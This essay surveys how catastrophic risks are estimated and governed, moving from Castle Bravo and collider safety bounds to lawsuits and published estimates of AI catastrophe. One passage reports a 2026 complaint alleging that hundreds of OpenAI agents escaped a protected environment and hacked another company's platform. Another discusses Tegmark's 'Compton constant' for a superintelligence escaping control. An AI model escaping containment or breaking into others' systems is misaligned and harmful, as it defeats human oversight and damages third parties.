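Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, is the best-known case of bomb designers getting a calculation badly wrong. They expected a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and got 15. Within hours, radioactive fallout reached several inhabited islands. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that about 665 islanders were overexposed to radiation. The fallout also hit a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

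The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a nuclear reaction. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. Lithium-6 produces tritium when it absorbs a neutron, and tritium fuses readily with deuterium. The designers supposedly expected lithium-7 to do nothing, but fast neutrons released tritium from it too, which more than doubled the yield. Ord and colleagues use this as their main example of a model that was too narrow. Nielsen (2026) tells the same story in *Which Future?*, a talk on the risks of artificial superintelligence, and is glad that physicists were wrong about lithium rather than nitrogen.

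Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. Physicists did know little about lithium-7 at the time. A paper published on the day of the test put the cross-section for one way of making tritium from it at 50 millibarns, and by July Los Alamos had an estimate of 325 millibarns for tritium production. But when Los Alamos simulated the bomb with modern computer codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield, and Livermore got similar results with its own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the original calculations misjudged how the bomb's materials behaved under extreme conditions, but they think the real reason may never be fully understood.

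A plausible but wrong account of the Castle Bravo error survived for decades, even in a paper about how experts make errors. The test is no longer evidence that the physicists missed an important reaction. It is still good evidence of argument error, because skilled physicists with every reason to be careful underestimated the yield by a factor of more than two.

The ignition calculation held up partly because the problem was easier. The designers of Castle Bravo had to predict the yield, so an error in either direction would make them wrong. LA-602 only had to show that air loses energy faster than it gains it, and at realistic temperatures its margin was far larger than the error at Castle Bravo. That margin would not have protected against a way of burning that the paper had not considered, a possibility it leaves open on its last page.

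One success and one failure are little evidence of how often such calculations fail. The comparison is also biased, because nobody would be alive to make it if the ignition calculation had failed.

### Survivor bias

The same problem affects some of the cosmic-ray evidence. If natural disasters destroyed 999 of 1,000 inhabited planets, the people on the last one would look back on billions of years without a disaster, just as they would if disasters never happened. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* argues that the Earth's survival therefore cannot show that such disasters are rare. Even if the vacuum decayed in a typical part of the universe every 10,000 years, any observers would be in a place that had escaped.

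Tegmark and Bostrom's remedy was to use evidence that could have turned out differently with people still alive to see it. If Mars had collapsed into a black hole or a lump of strange matter, astronomers on Earth could still detect its pull on the other planets. Astronomers also see planets passing in front of other stars, and stars more than 10 billion years old. These planets and stars would not have survived if nature often made dangerous black holes or strangelets.

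Vacuum decay needs a different approach. It spreads at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming, and every observer sees an undamaged universe. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the age of the Earth. If the vacuum decays at a constant average rate of once every *τ* years in any given place, the chance that the place is still intact after *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/*τ*). When *τ* is short, few places last long enough to form planets late, so most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early.

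The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this date with an estimate of when habitable planets form. They ruled out an average time between catastrophes (*τ*) below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and below 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence. They rounded this to at most one catastrophe per billion years, or 10⁻⁹ a year. They assumed that natural collisions would trigger a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, so their bound for accelerators was 10⁻¹² a year.

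Kent objected that the Earth's late formation provides no evidence about most disasters. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet, and a strangelet that arrived before the Solar System formed would probably not have stayed nearby. If disasters can strike only after a planet has formed, planets that form early and late are equally likely to survive for a given time. The objection does not apply to vacuum decay, which would ruin a region of space before any planet formed there. The extended version of the paper thanks Kent for spotting loopholes and uses the formation date only for vacuum decay.

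Kent also disputed the factor of 1,000 and credited Rainer Plaga, who later criticized the LHC, with stressing the point. Under sufficiently cautious assumptions, the RHIC review supports a factor of only 10. That would weaken the bound to 10⁻¹⁰ a year, even if the rest of the calculation were right.

Thomas (2024) disputes that survivor bias is a problem, arguing in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that long survival is evidence that disasters are rare. Suppose that in a safe universe every planet survives, and in a dangerous one only one in 1,000 does. If the two seemed equally likely beforehand, Thomas would say that people who find themselves alive should favour the safe universe by 1,000 to 1. He thinks they should judge by the evidence they have, even though they could not have observed their own extinction.

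Thomas illustrates this with a woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only large fish. Normally her catch would not be evidence about whether the pond contains small fish. But if she knew that the net was designed to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes would be good evidence that the pond contained no small fish. He thinks the Earth's long survival is informative in a similar way. The disagreement depends on whether people may treat their own existence as evidence, which philosophers have not settled.

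### Which evidence the bias affects

Survivor bias does not affect the supernova argument, because astronomers would have survived to see stars exploding in other galaxies. It also does not affect the white dwarf argument for the LHC, but it can affect the arguments from the survival of the Earth and the Sun.

The Moon's survival may not be independent evidence of safety. Dar and colleagues expected strange matter to release several MeV for every proton or neutron it absorbed. If the whole Moon had converted to strange matter in a runaway reaction, enough energy would have reached the Earth to boil the oceans many thousands of times over. People could observe a converted Moon only if the conversion had been slow or had released little of this energy. Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for the possibility that one body's destruction could lead to another's, which is one reason they looked at planets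 around other stars.

Vacuum decay is the worst case in principle, because the bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ for ten years of RHIC rests entirely on the fact that people exist. In practice, correcting for this weakens the bound only about tenfold. The bound was based on about 10⁴⁷ natural collisions over some 10 billion years, or roughly 10³⁷ a year. If these cause at most one catastrophe per billion years, the risk per collision is at most about 10⁻⁴⁶, and the bound for RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions becomes about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. The published figure of 10⁻¹² a year is much higher because it uses a single cautious conversion for every kind of disaster.

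Ord and colleagues point out that RHIC had been running for five years before anyone corrected this flaw. This is a fair example of experts missing a flaw, though this one turned out to matter very little.

### Bad physics and independent arguments

The RHIC reviewers, Jaffe and colleagues, replied to critics who kept looking for gaps that no bound can survive arbitrarily unfavorable assumptions about physics. They thought it reasonable to assume that the laws of physics do not suddenly break down under conditions only slightly different from those already explored. They also pointed out that an assumption that defeats the cosmic-ray evidence, such as strangelets forming only at rest, removes one reason for ruling out a dangerous strangelet but does not make one any more likely.

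This is a good answer to the charge that a gap in the evidence is a sign of danger. It is a weaker answer to the possibility that the safety argument is wrong, which could be because of an honest mistake as well as far-fetched physics.

Independent arguments are a better defence, because all of them have to fail for a disaster to happen. A strangelet disaster, for example, needs strange matter that is stable in bulk, lasts long enough in small lumps, has a negative charge and can form in collisions. If these four conditions were independent and each had a one in 100 chance of being met, the combined chance would be one in 100 million.

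Multiplying the probabilities is wrong if one misunderstanding could undermine several arguments at once. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that physicists are badly wrong about strange matter, and that if they are, each of the four conditions has an even chance of being met. The chance of all four being met is then 1/1,000 × 1/16, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is 6,000 times higher than before. Dependence between the conditions can also lower the risk, because the stronger quark forces that could give a strangelet a negative charge would also make it less stable.

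Ord and colleagues also recommended having other people repeat the calculations and testing the method on smaller, more common accidents. A lottery operator can trust a probability far below one in a million because the same reasoning also predicts how often people win small prizes, which the operator can check. This kind of test isn't possible for colliders because there are no minor strangelet accidents to count.

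### What is left of the collider figures

Most of the published bounds still hold if the argument behind them is right, but none of them is an upper bound on the total risk, which also includes the chance that the argument is wrong.

| Figure | Main weakness | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| RHIC, supernova bound: 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years | About 30 steps, and it fails if strangelets decay before stars form | A bound free of survivor bias, provided its assumptions hold |
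| RHIC, best lunar bound: 2 × 10⁻¹¹ over ten years | Iron has to stand in for gold, and observers might not have survived the Moon's conversion | Supporting evidence, but not the number |
| RHIC, vacuum decay: 2 × 10⁻³⁶ over ten years | It rests on human survival, and argument error is far larger | About 2 × 10⁻³⁵ after correction, if the argument is sound |
| Accelerators in general: 10⁻¹² a year | It assumes that natural disasters are 1,000 times as frequent | 10⁻¹⁰ a year on more cautious assumptions |
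| LHC, Mangano's remark: below 10⁻⁴⁰ | No published derivation | A sign of his confidence, not a measure of total risk |

Suppose the supernova argument has a one in 10 chance of failing, which is not unreasonable given the gaps Kent found. If it fails, the risk estimate depends only on the theory. If the four conditions are independent, the theory leaves a risk of one in 100 million, so the possibility of failure adds only 10⁻⁹ to the published supernova bound. With the shared misunderstanding, it adds about 6 × 10⁻⁶, or roughly 37,000 expected deaths among the 6 billion people alive when RHIC started. All these inputs are guesses, but neither RHIC review provided better ones.

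## Lawsuits to stop an experiment and the question of who decides

The physicists who reviewed the colliders' safety came from the field that wanted the experiments, so some opponents asked judges to intervene. No court ruled on whether the risk was acceptable, and most never reached that question.

Walter Wagner, one of the two readers whose letters to *Scientific American* started the RHIC controversy, sued over the collider in San Francisco in 1999 and in New York in 2000. H. Kimball Hansen, a retired professor of astronomy, called the supernova argument "wholly faulty" in an affidavit supporting the San Francisco suit. According to the law professor Eric Johnson, neither suit led to a meaningful review of the risk.

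In 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho, who described himself as a leading researcher in "Time Theory", sued over the LHC in Hawaii without a lawyer. A 1969 US law requires the government to study the environmental effects of its major projects. Wagner and Sancho argued that the law applied because the government had helped fund the LHC, and they wanted the machine halted until the study was done. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case because the government's involvement was too slight to give her jurisdiction under that law. *The Black Hole Case* recounts that she treated the plaintiffs with respect and wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", though she suggested that it belonged in politics.

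The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in August 2010 on another ground. It held that a speculative fear of future harm did not give Wagner standing, the right to bring a case. It added that the United States did not control CERN, so the lack of an American environmental study could not cause the destruction of the Earth that Wagner feared.

CERN's treaties with Switzerland and France protect it from those countries' courts. One plaintiff therefore tried to make the German government use its membership of CERN to keep the LHC from running at full power. The German Constitutional Court refused to take the case in February 2010 because the plaintiff had not explained coherently how the collider could cause the disaster. It held that such an explanation was necessary however large the feared harm. Ord and colleagues had made a similar distinction between colliders and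 dropping a pencil. This distinction separates worries that deserve a hearing from those that don't, but it doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable.

| Suit | What the plaintiffs wanted | Why it failed | Did the court weigh the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 1999, and New York, 2000 | A halt to RHIC | Existing law let courts avoid the question, in Johnson's view | No |
| Zurich, 2008 | A halt to the LHC | CERN's treaty immunity | No |
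| European Court of Human Rights, 2008 | An emergency order against the LHC | The court refused in a short email | It gave no reasons |
| *Sancho v. US Department of Energy*, Hawaii, 2008 | An environmental study, and a halt until it was complete | No jurisdiction and, on appeal, no standing | No |
| German Constitutional Court, 2010 | German action at CERN against full-power running | No coherent account of the danger | Only whether the plaintiff had described a plausible one |

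### Whether a court can forbid a risk

Even if CERN had appeared in court, a judge would have had to decide whether danger alone is a reason to stop an activity. American courts rarely stop one on that ground, because the feared injury may never happen and because police and regulators usually deal with dangerous behaviour before a court has to.

The closest precedent in *The Black Hole Case* is a 1946 dispute in the mountains of Kentucky. A railway wanted a mining company to stop removing the coal pillars that held up the ground near the track. The two sides called equal numbers of experts. The trial judge refused to order a halt, partly because a landslide would kill people only if it struck a passing train. The appeals court agreed that the odds were against a disaster but reversed his decision: "A court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds."

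Taken literally, that sentence would forbid the railway as well as the mine. The case also helps the collider's opponents less than it seems to. Everybody knew that landslides can kill people, and the trial judge had found that the ground would probably slip, whereas the doubt about the LHC was whether the danger existed.

A judge can order a temporary halt before a full trial, sometimes after a hearing only ten days into the case. One version of the legal test requires the plaintiffs to raise "serious questions" and show that they would suffer far more without the order than the defendant would with it. The loss of the Earth easily meets the second condition, so the decision depends on whether the questions are serious. To judge their seriousness from the physics, the judge would have to assess the paper by Giddings and Mangano. John Ellis, the CERN theorist who helped write the 2008 safety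 review, thought even well-educated physicists from other fields might not follow that paper.

The usual legal tools are little help in these lawsuits. American judges screen expert evidence partly by asking whether other scientists can test a theory and whether they generally accept it. But testing the theory would mean running the collider, and the scientists who accept its safety are the ones whose judgement the plaintiffs are challenging. Cost-benefit analysis is no more reliable. Johnson reran Posner's calculation for RHIC with annual benefits of $350 million instead of $250 million and a life valued at $35,000 instead of $50,000. These guesses were as defensible as Posner's, and they changed a net loss of $100 million into a gain of $1.1 billion.

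### Judging the physicists

Johnson's solution in *The Black Hole Case* is for the judge to examine the people and institutions behind the assurance. He divides this into four questions:

- Is the theory too new or too unsettled to rely on?
- How likely is it that the work contains an ordinary mistake?
- Could group pressure or self-deception have affected the scientists' judgement?
- Do the scientists have something to gain from the answer?

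A judge can investigate all four without solving an equation. For example, the white dwarf argument relied on eight stars, and for five of them Giddings and Mangano cited observations from a single 2007 paper. The astronomers who took those measurements could hardly have known that anyone would use them in a safety case, so they may have taken less care than a safety case deserves.

Johnson cites the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 as an example of group pressure. Investigators blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that damaged the shuttle. His evidence about CERN is weaker. At a talk there in August 2008, Ellis asked anyone who believed that microscopic black holes would be stable to raise a hand, then joked that he was holding a laser. Johnson took this as a warning to dissenters, but the joke is weak evidence of that. A court could order CERN to hand over documents and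 question its scientists under oath, which would show whether any of them had kept quiet about their doubts.

Physicists had career reasons to keep quiet about any doubts. One who objected and was wrong would look foolish. One who was right would get no credit, because either the collider would run and the disaster would kill everyone, or the objection would stop it and nobody would learn whether the danger was real. Johnson also thought that CERN's relying largely on its own employees to declare the LHC safe would be a scandal if a drug company did the same with a drug. He considered a disaster very unlikely and took no position on whether a judge should stop the collider.

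This method only partly makes up for a judge's ignorance of physics. Bias and group pressure are evidence that a safety argument may be flawed, but a biased panel can be right, and how dangerous a flaw would be still depends on physics. Most large laboratories have spent heavily and employ people who believe in the project, so a judge who relied on these signs alone would stop harmless experiments along with dangerous ones. The signs are a better reason to order an independent review than to halt an experiment for years.

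Johnson's own work shows that an outsider can check some things. *The Black Hole Case* repeatedly states that the RHIC reviewers were comfortable with a risk of one in 5,000, a figure he took from the published version of Kent's paper. He later tried to derive the figure from the reviewers' report and could not. He wrote to Kent, who corrected it to one in 10,000 in 2015, eleven years after Kent's paper was published.

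### Agencies that approve their own experiments

The second article, from 2016, is about who decides in the United States. Johnson points out that a one-in-a-million risk to one person often prompts the Environmental Protection Agency or the Food and Drug Administration to act against a company, whereas reviewers of the Department of Energy's own collider called a one-in-10,000 bound comfortable.

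The contrast is slightly overstated, because the one-in-10,000 figure was a bound rather than an estimate. Johnson also acknowledges that one in a million is often only a starting point. At contaminated sites, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency may accept a lifetime risk of up to one in 10,000 for the people most exposed. But his main complaint, that nobody outside the department had to approve the risk, does not depend on these numbers.

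The arrangement dates from 1946, when Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission to take over from the Manhattan Project and let the commission write its own safety rules. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and gave a new regulator power over commercial nuclear plants, but very little over the government's own research. The Department of Energy inherited the right to regulate itself. The department and its predecessors buried radioactive waste in cardboard boxes and injected people with plutonium without their knowledge. Studies by the nuclear regulator in the 1990s recommended outside supervision, but the plan stalled.

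The courts are not a reliable check on dangerous federal experiments. People can sue the federal government only if it has agreed to allow that kind of suit. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people claim damages after an injury, which would not help if an experiment destroyed the world, and it exempts decisions that involve an agency's discretion. The Administrative Procedure Act governs how agencies make rules and settle disputes but contains almost nothing about experiments. A judge could interpret it as allowing a challenge to an experiment, but could just as easily decline.

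In 1997 a group sued in Hawaii to stop NASA from launching the Cassini spacecraft, which carried plutonium to generate electricity. Nobody disputed the danger, and NASA itself projected that about 5,000 people would die if Cassini burned up in the atmosphere. That suit did not produce a meaningful review of the risk either.

Brookhaven had no outside regulator to make it reconsider. It extended and upgraded RHIC, and began colliding copper and uranium as well as gold, without a new safety assessment. When Johnson and a colleague asked about this in 2014, two Brookhaven physicists replied that the collisions so far had caused no problem. But a strangelet from one of those collisions could in theory grow inside the Earth for years before anyone noticed.

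Johnson concludes that agencies are likely to misjudge rare disasters they might cause, and that generalist judges may do better because they have no stake in the project. He also admits that if judges always chose caution when they could not follow the science, anyone could stop an experiment because it was complicated. A temporary order against the LHC could have lasted for years and left thousands of people idle. It would probably have delayed the discovery of the Higgs boson, which the LHC's experiments announced in 2012.

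Judge Gillmor's view that the question is political is harder to rebut. Johnson doubts that politicians will take seriously a danger that sounds like science fiction. But a judge in Hawaii has no more authority to decide for the rest of the world than a laboratory in Geneva does, so a court order would not answer the objection that most of the people at risk never consented. Courts seem better suited to requiring an independent assessment than to choosing an acceptable risk figure.

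### The 2026 suit against AI companies

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices. The plaintiffs allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as their computer systems. The practices they call unlawful include building AI that improves itself and trying to create superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). As of 13 November, the day after the filing, no court had ruled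 on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the allegation that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a protected environment and hacked into another company's platform. It then quotes the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. This warning supports the case for stopping the companies in advance, because a court normally prefers to award money afterwards if money would be an adequate remedy.

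The collider laboratories denied any danger, so their opponents had to persuade a judge that the physicists were wrong. The AI plaintiffs say that the defendants "are not wrong" about the danger but have no right to impose it. A judge can therefore find that the questions are serious without choosing between rival theories. The AI companies' warnings are also more credible than CERN's reassurances, because companies have an obvious motive to play down the risks of their products. However, they can use warnings to advertise how powerful those products are.

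The warnings are still weaker evidence than they appear, because a forecast about the future of AI covers what every developer might do over many years, while the judge has to decide how much danger these five companies' next models would add. The Cassini case also shows that a court may decline to weigh a risk even when the defendant has published the likely death toll.

The plaintiffs have some advantages that Wagner lacked. The defendants are private companies, without CERN's treaty protection or the federal government's immunity. The nonprofits also say they have already suffered a loss, because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. If the court accepts that, they may avoid the standing problem that ended the Hawaii case.

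But they are asking for far more than Wagner, whose win would have paused one machine. This suit could stop new models at five of the world's leading AI companies. A judge may well decide, as Gillmor did, that such a choice belongs to elected politicians. Congress has so far not regulated the technology, and President Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves, so they judge their own experiments, much as the Department of Energy does.

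## Estimates of AI catastrophe and proposed limits on it

The plaintiffs in the San Francisco suit treat the AI companies' warnings as admissions. How much the warnings prove depends on what people were estimating and how they arrived at their numbers. Published figures for an AI catastrophe range from under 0.1% to over 99%, and many are answers to different questions.

### What AI researchers answered

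The often-quoted figure of 5% comes from an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. About 20,000 people received an invitation, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so roughly 14% replied.

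Nearly all respondents answered a question about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They had to assume that someone would eventually build such machines, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answer for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%, and the mean was 9%. 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

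Each person also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The broadest question was how likely future AI advances were to cause this, with no time limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 replies. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

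Another version asked only about disasters that happen because people cannot control advanced AI. Every such disaster would also count under the broader question, so the answers should have been lower. Instead the median was 10%, twice as high, probably because people answer in round numbers. On the broad question, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, and on the narrow one 51% did. That small difference, which could be chance, put the share above half and so moved the median from 5% to 10%. A difference between a 5% and a 10% median in such surveys therefore means very little.

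These answers are also hard to convert into expected deaths. Five per cent of 8 billion people is 400 million, but people could survive being "disempowered", so the figure implied by the survey is lower by an unknown amount.

The survey's low response rate may have inflated its estimates if worried researchers were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but nobody can check whether the people who did not reply held similar opinions. In an extreme example of how large this effect can be, the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the talks began.

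The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich criticised the survey's framing. A larger University College London survey of more than 4,200 AI researchers, conducted in the summer of 2024, asked about attitudes instead. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% thought that AI had more benefits than risks and 9% thought the reverse. Asked in an open question what worried them most, only 3% prioritised existential risk. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is far more likely.

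The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, so it did not change after ChatGPT was released. It is unclear whether it has changed since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People with very different estimates of the risk could support that policy.

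### Forecasters' panels

AI researchers know the technology but have no special record of predicting its effects. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, therefore puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys and wrote out their reasons.

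The panel's ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which is far less severe than extinction. The experts estimated the chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

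| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even the smallest figure in the table is large compared with those in the physics cases. A 0.08% chance of losing at least 800 million people means at least 640,000 expected deaths, about 27 times as many as the three-in-a-million risk attributed to Compton would imply for today's population.

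In their written reasons, the forecasters broadly accepted that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to come first and force governments to act before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

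Experts and superforecasters have disagreed much more about extinction. In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues describe, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The superforecasters' record is some reason to trust their estimate, but they earned it mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within months or a few years. Nobody has a track record on events 75 years away, or on human extinction, which would leave no one to score the forecasts.

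### p(doom)

Most numbers in public debate come from individuals. People in the industry call a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe their p(doom), a term that reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and wrote that AI could kill all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

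Hubinger's statement is unusually clear because it specifies both the event and the period. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes it correctly but then misstates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, which cuts the period from ten years to about four.

The heads of the companies have been vaguer. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) lists estimates of 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai and 20% from Elon Musk, who owns xAI (Musk's figure is from 2024). None of these estimates includes a date by which the disaster would happen, and not all of them refer to extinction. Amodei earlier gave a range of 10% to 25% for the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation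 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A permanent dictatorship might qualify, or a war that most people survived. Sam Altman of OpenAI gave no number in September 2026, telling Axios only that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

Other people's estimates vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, at 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, declined to give a number but thought doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

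Shendruk complains that a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement, which is true of low figures as well as high ones. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman goes further and calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. Klainerman (2026) argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that today's systems improve particular components under human direction, and that nobody has shown how they could sustain their own improvement without people. If he is right, AI is less likely to rapidly outgrow human control. But people could still cause a catastrophe by using AI to build biological weapons, for example, which would not require self-improving AI.

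Some forecasters avoid part of the vagueness by stating their conditions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competition between AI developers, takes 75% as the chance of catastrophe if they race at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It calculates that the chance would fall to 5.8% if all the developers followed a common safety rule, or to 3.8% if the starting figure were 25%. These results depend heavily on guesses, but they show why a single p(doom) is hard to interpret. Somebody who gives 20% may expect a very dangerous race or a coordinated effort that mostly works.

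### The Compton constant

In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2005 bound on accelerator risks, proposed that AI companies calculate a Compton constant, the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told The Guardian (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025). He hoped that a figure agreed on by several companies would create the political will for international safety rules.

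Tegmark's own figure was 90%. It accompanied a technical paper on whether weaker AI systems can reliably supervise stronger ones, which he wrote with three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The 90% figure applies only if somebody has already built a superintelligence and is relying on supervision of this kind to control it. It does not account for the chance that nobody builds one, or that developers wait for a better method of control. It is therefore not a forecast for present systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios summarises it, found that today's AI is not capable of making humanity lose control.

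The Guardian described the 90% as the probability that a highly advanced AI "would pose an existential threat", which is easy to misread as the probability of extinction. To get from one to the other takes two more numbers:

chance of catastrophe through loss of control = chance that superintelligence is built × Compton constant × chance that an escape ends in catastrophe

If the first and last terms were both 50%, for example, a Compton constant of 90% would give a 22.5% chance of catastrophe. If they were both 10%, it would give 0.9%. A company could therefore calculate the Compton constant perfectly and still know little about the overall risk.

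The name is also slightly misleading, because the number Pearl Buck attributed to Compton was mainly a limit on the risk he would accept, while Tegmark's constant is only an estimate of the risk. Two companies could agree that the constant was 5% and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

The next table sets the main figures side by side.

| Who | What would count | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
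| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Amodei, reported in 2025 | Catastrophic harm to humanity | No limit | 25% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone | About 2036 | Above 10% |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Catastrophe, if developers race at full speed | During the race | 75% |
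| Tegmark, 2025 | A superintelligence escapes control | After someone builds it | 90% |

### Russell's nuclear comparison

The best-known numerical limit for AI comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. He starts from nuclear power, as Martin Rees did for colliders. Russell argues that if people accept a one in 10 million chance of a meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Shortform (2025), summarising a December 2025 podcast interview, gives his limit as less than one in 100 million a year.

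Both ends of Russell's ratio imply that AI now carries an extinction risk of about 0.1% a year (10⁻⁸ × 100,000, or 10⁻⁹ × a million), or roughly 10% over a century. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade implies a yearly risk of about 1% or higher, which is a million or more times Russell's limit.

The limit is fairly lenient. With 8 billion people alive, it allows 8 to 80 expected deaths a year. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, scaling the reactor target by the number of deaths, as Kent did with the radiation rules, would give a much stricter limit of about one in 80 trillion a year. But for Russell's argument, the limit only has to be one that nearly everybody would find reasonable, and the published estimates for AI exceed even this lenient one by a wide margin.

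Any such limit would be difficult to apply, partly because somebody would have to decide whether it covered one model, one company or the whole industry. Nuclear engineers can also estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure records of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable records for a loss of control. Madhyamam's *AI guru Stuart Russell warns of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster* reports that Russell also urged policymakers to define acceptable levels of risk that vary with the consequences.

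For *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked 111 national security practitioners and policymakers to compare the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe with the highest probability at which they would continue to push for American leadership in AI. Of these, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. The group is small and hardly represents the public, but its members probably care more than most people about staying ahead of China. Their answers suggest that critics of the industry are not the only people whose stated limits conflict with actual policy.

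### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung examined how a company might use such limits. A risk threshold is a direct limit on the amount of risk. Their example is a rule that an AI system must add no more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. A capability threshold is instead a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, at which a model counts as too dangerous without extra protection.

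"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" considers risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds, because harm is what people want to limit. But risk estimates are not yet reliable enough to depend on. The paper therefore recommends that a company first decide how much risk it will accept, use that to set its capability thresholds, and make most of its decisions by testing capabilities. It also argues that regulators have more right than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

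The leading companies have largely adopted the capability thresholds without publishing the acceptable risk behind them. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework distinguishes "High" from "Critical" capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and Google DeepMind has a similar set of critical capability levels. A model that reaches one of these levels needs stronger safeguards. The levels are useful because a company can test a model by setting it tasks and counting how many it completes. But somebody still has to judge how much danger remains once the safeguards are in place, and outsiders have no published number to compare with that judgement.

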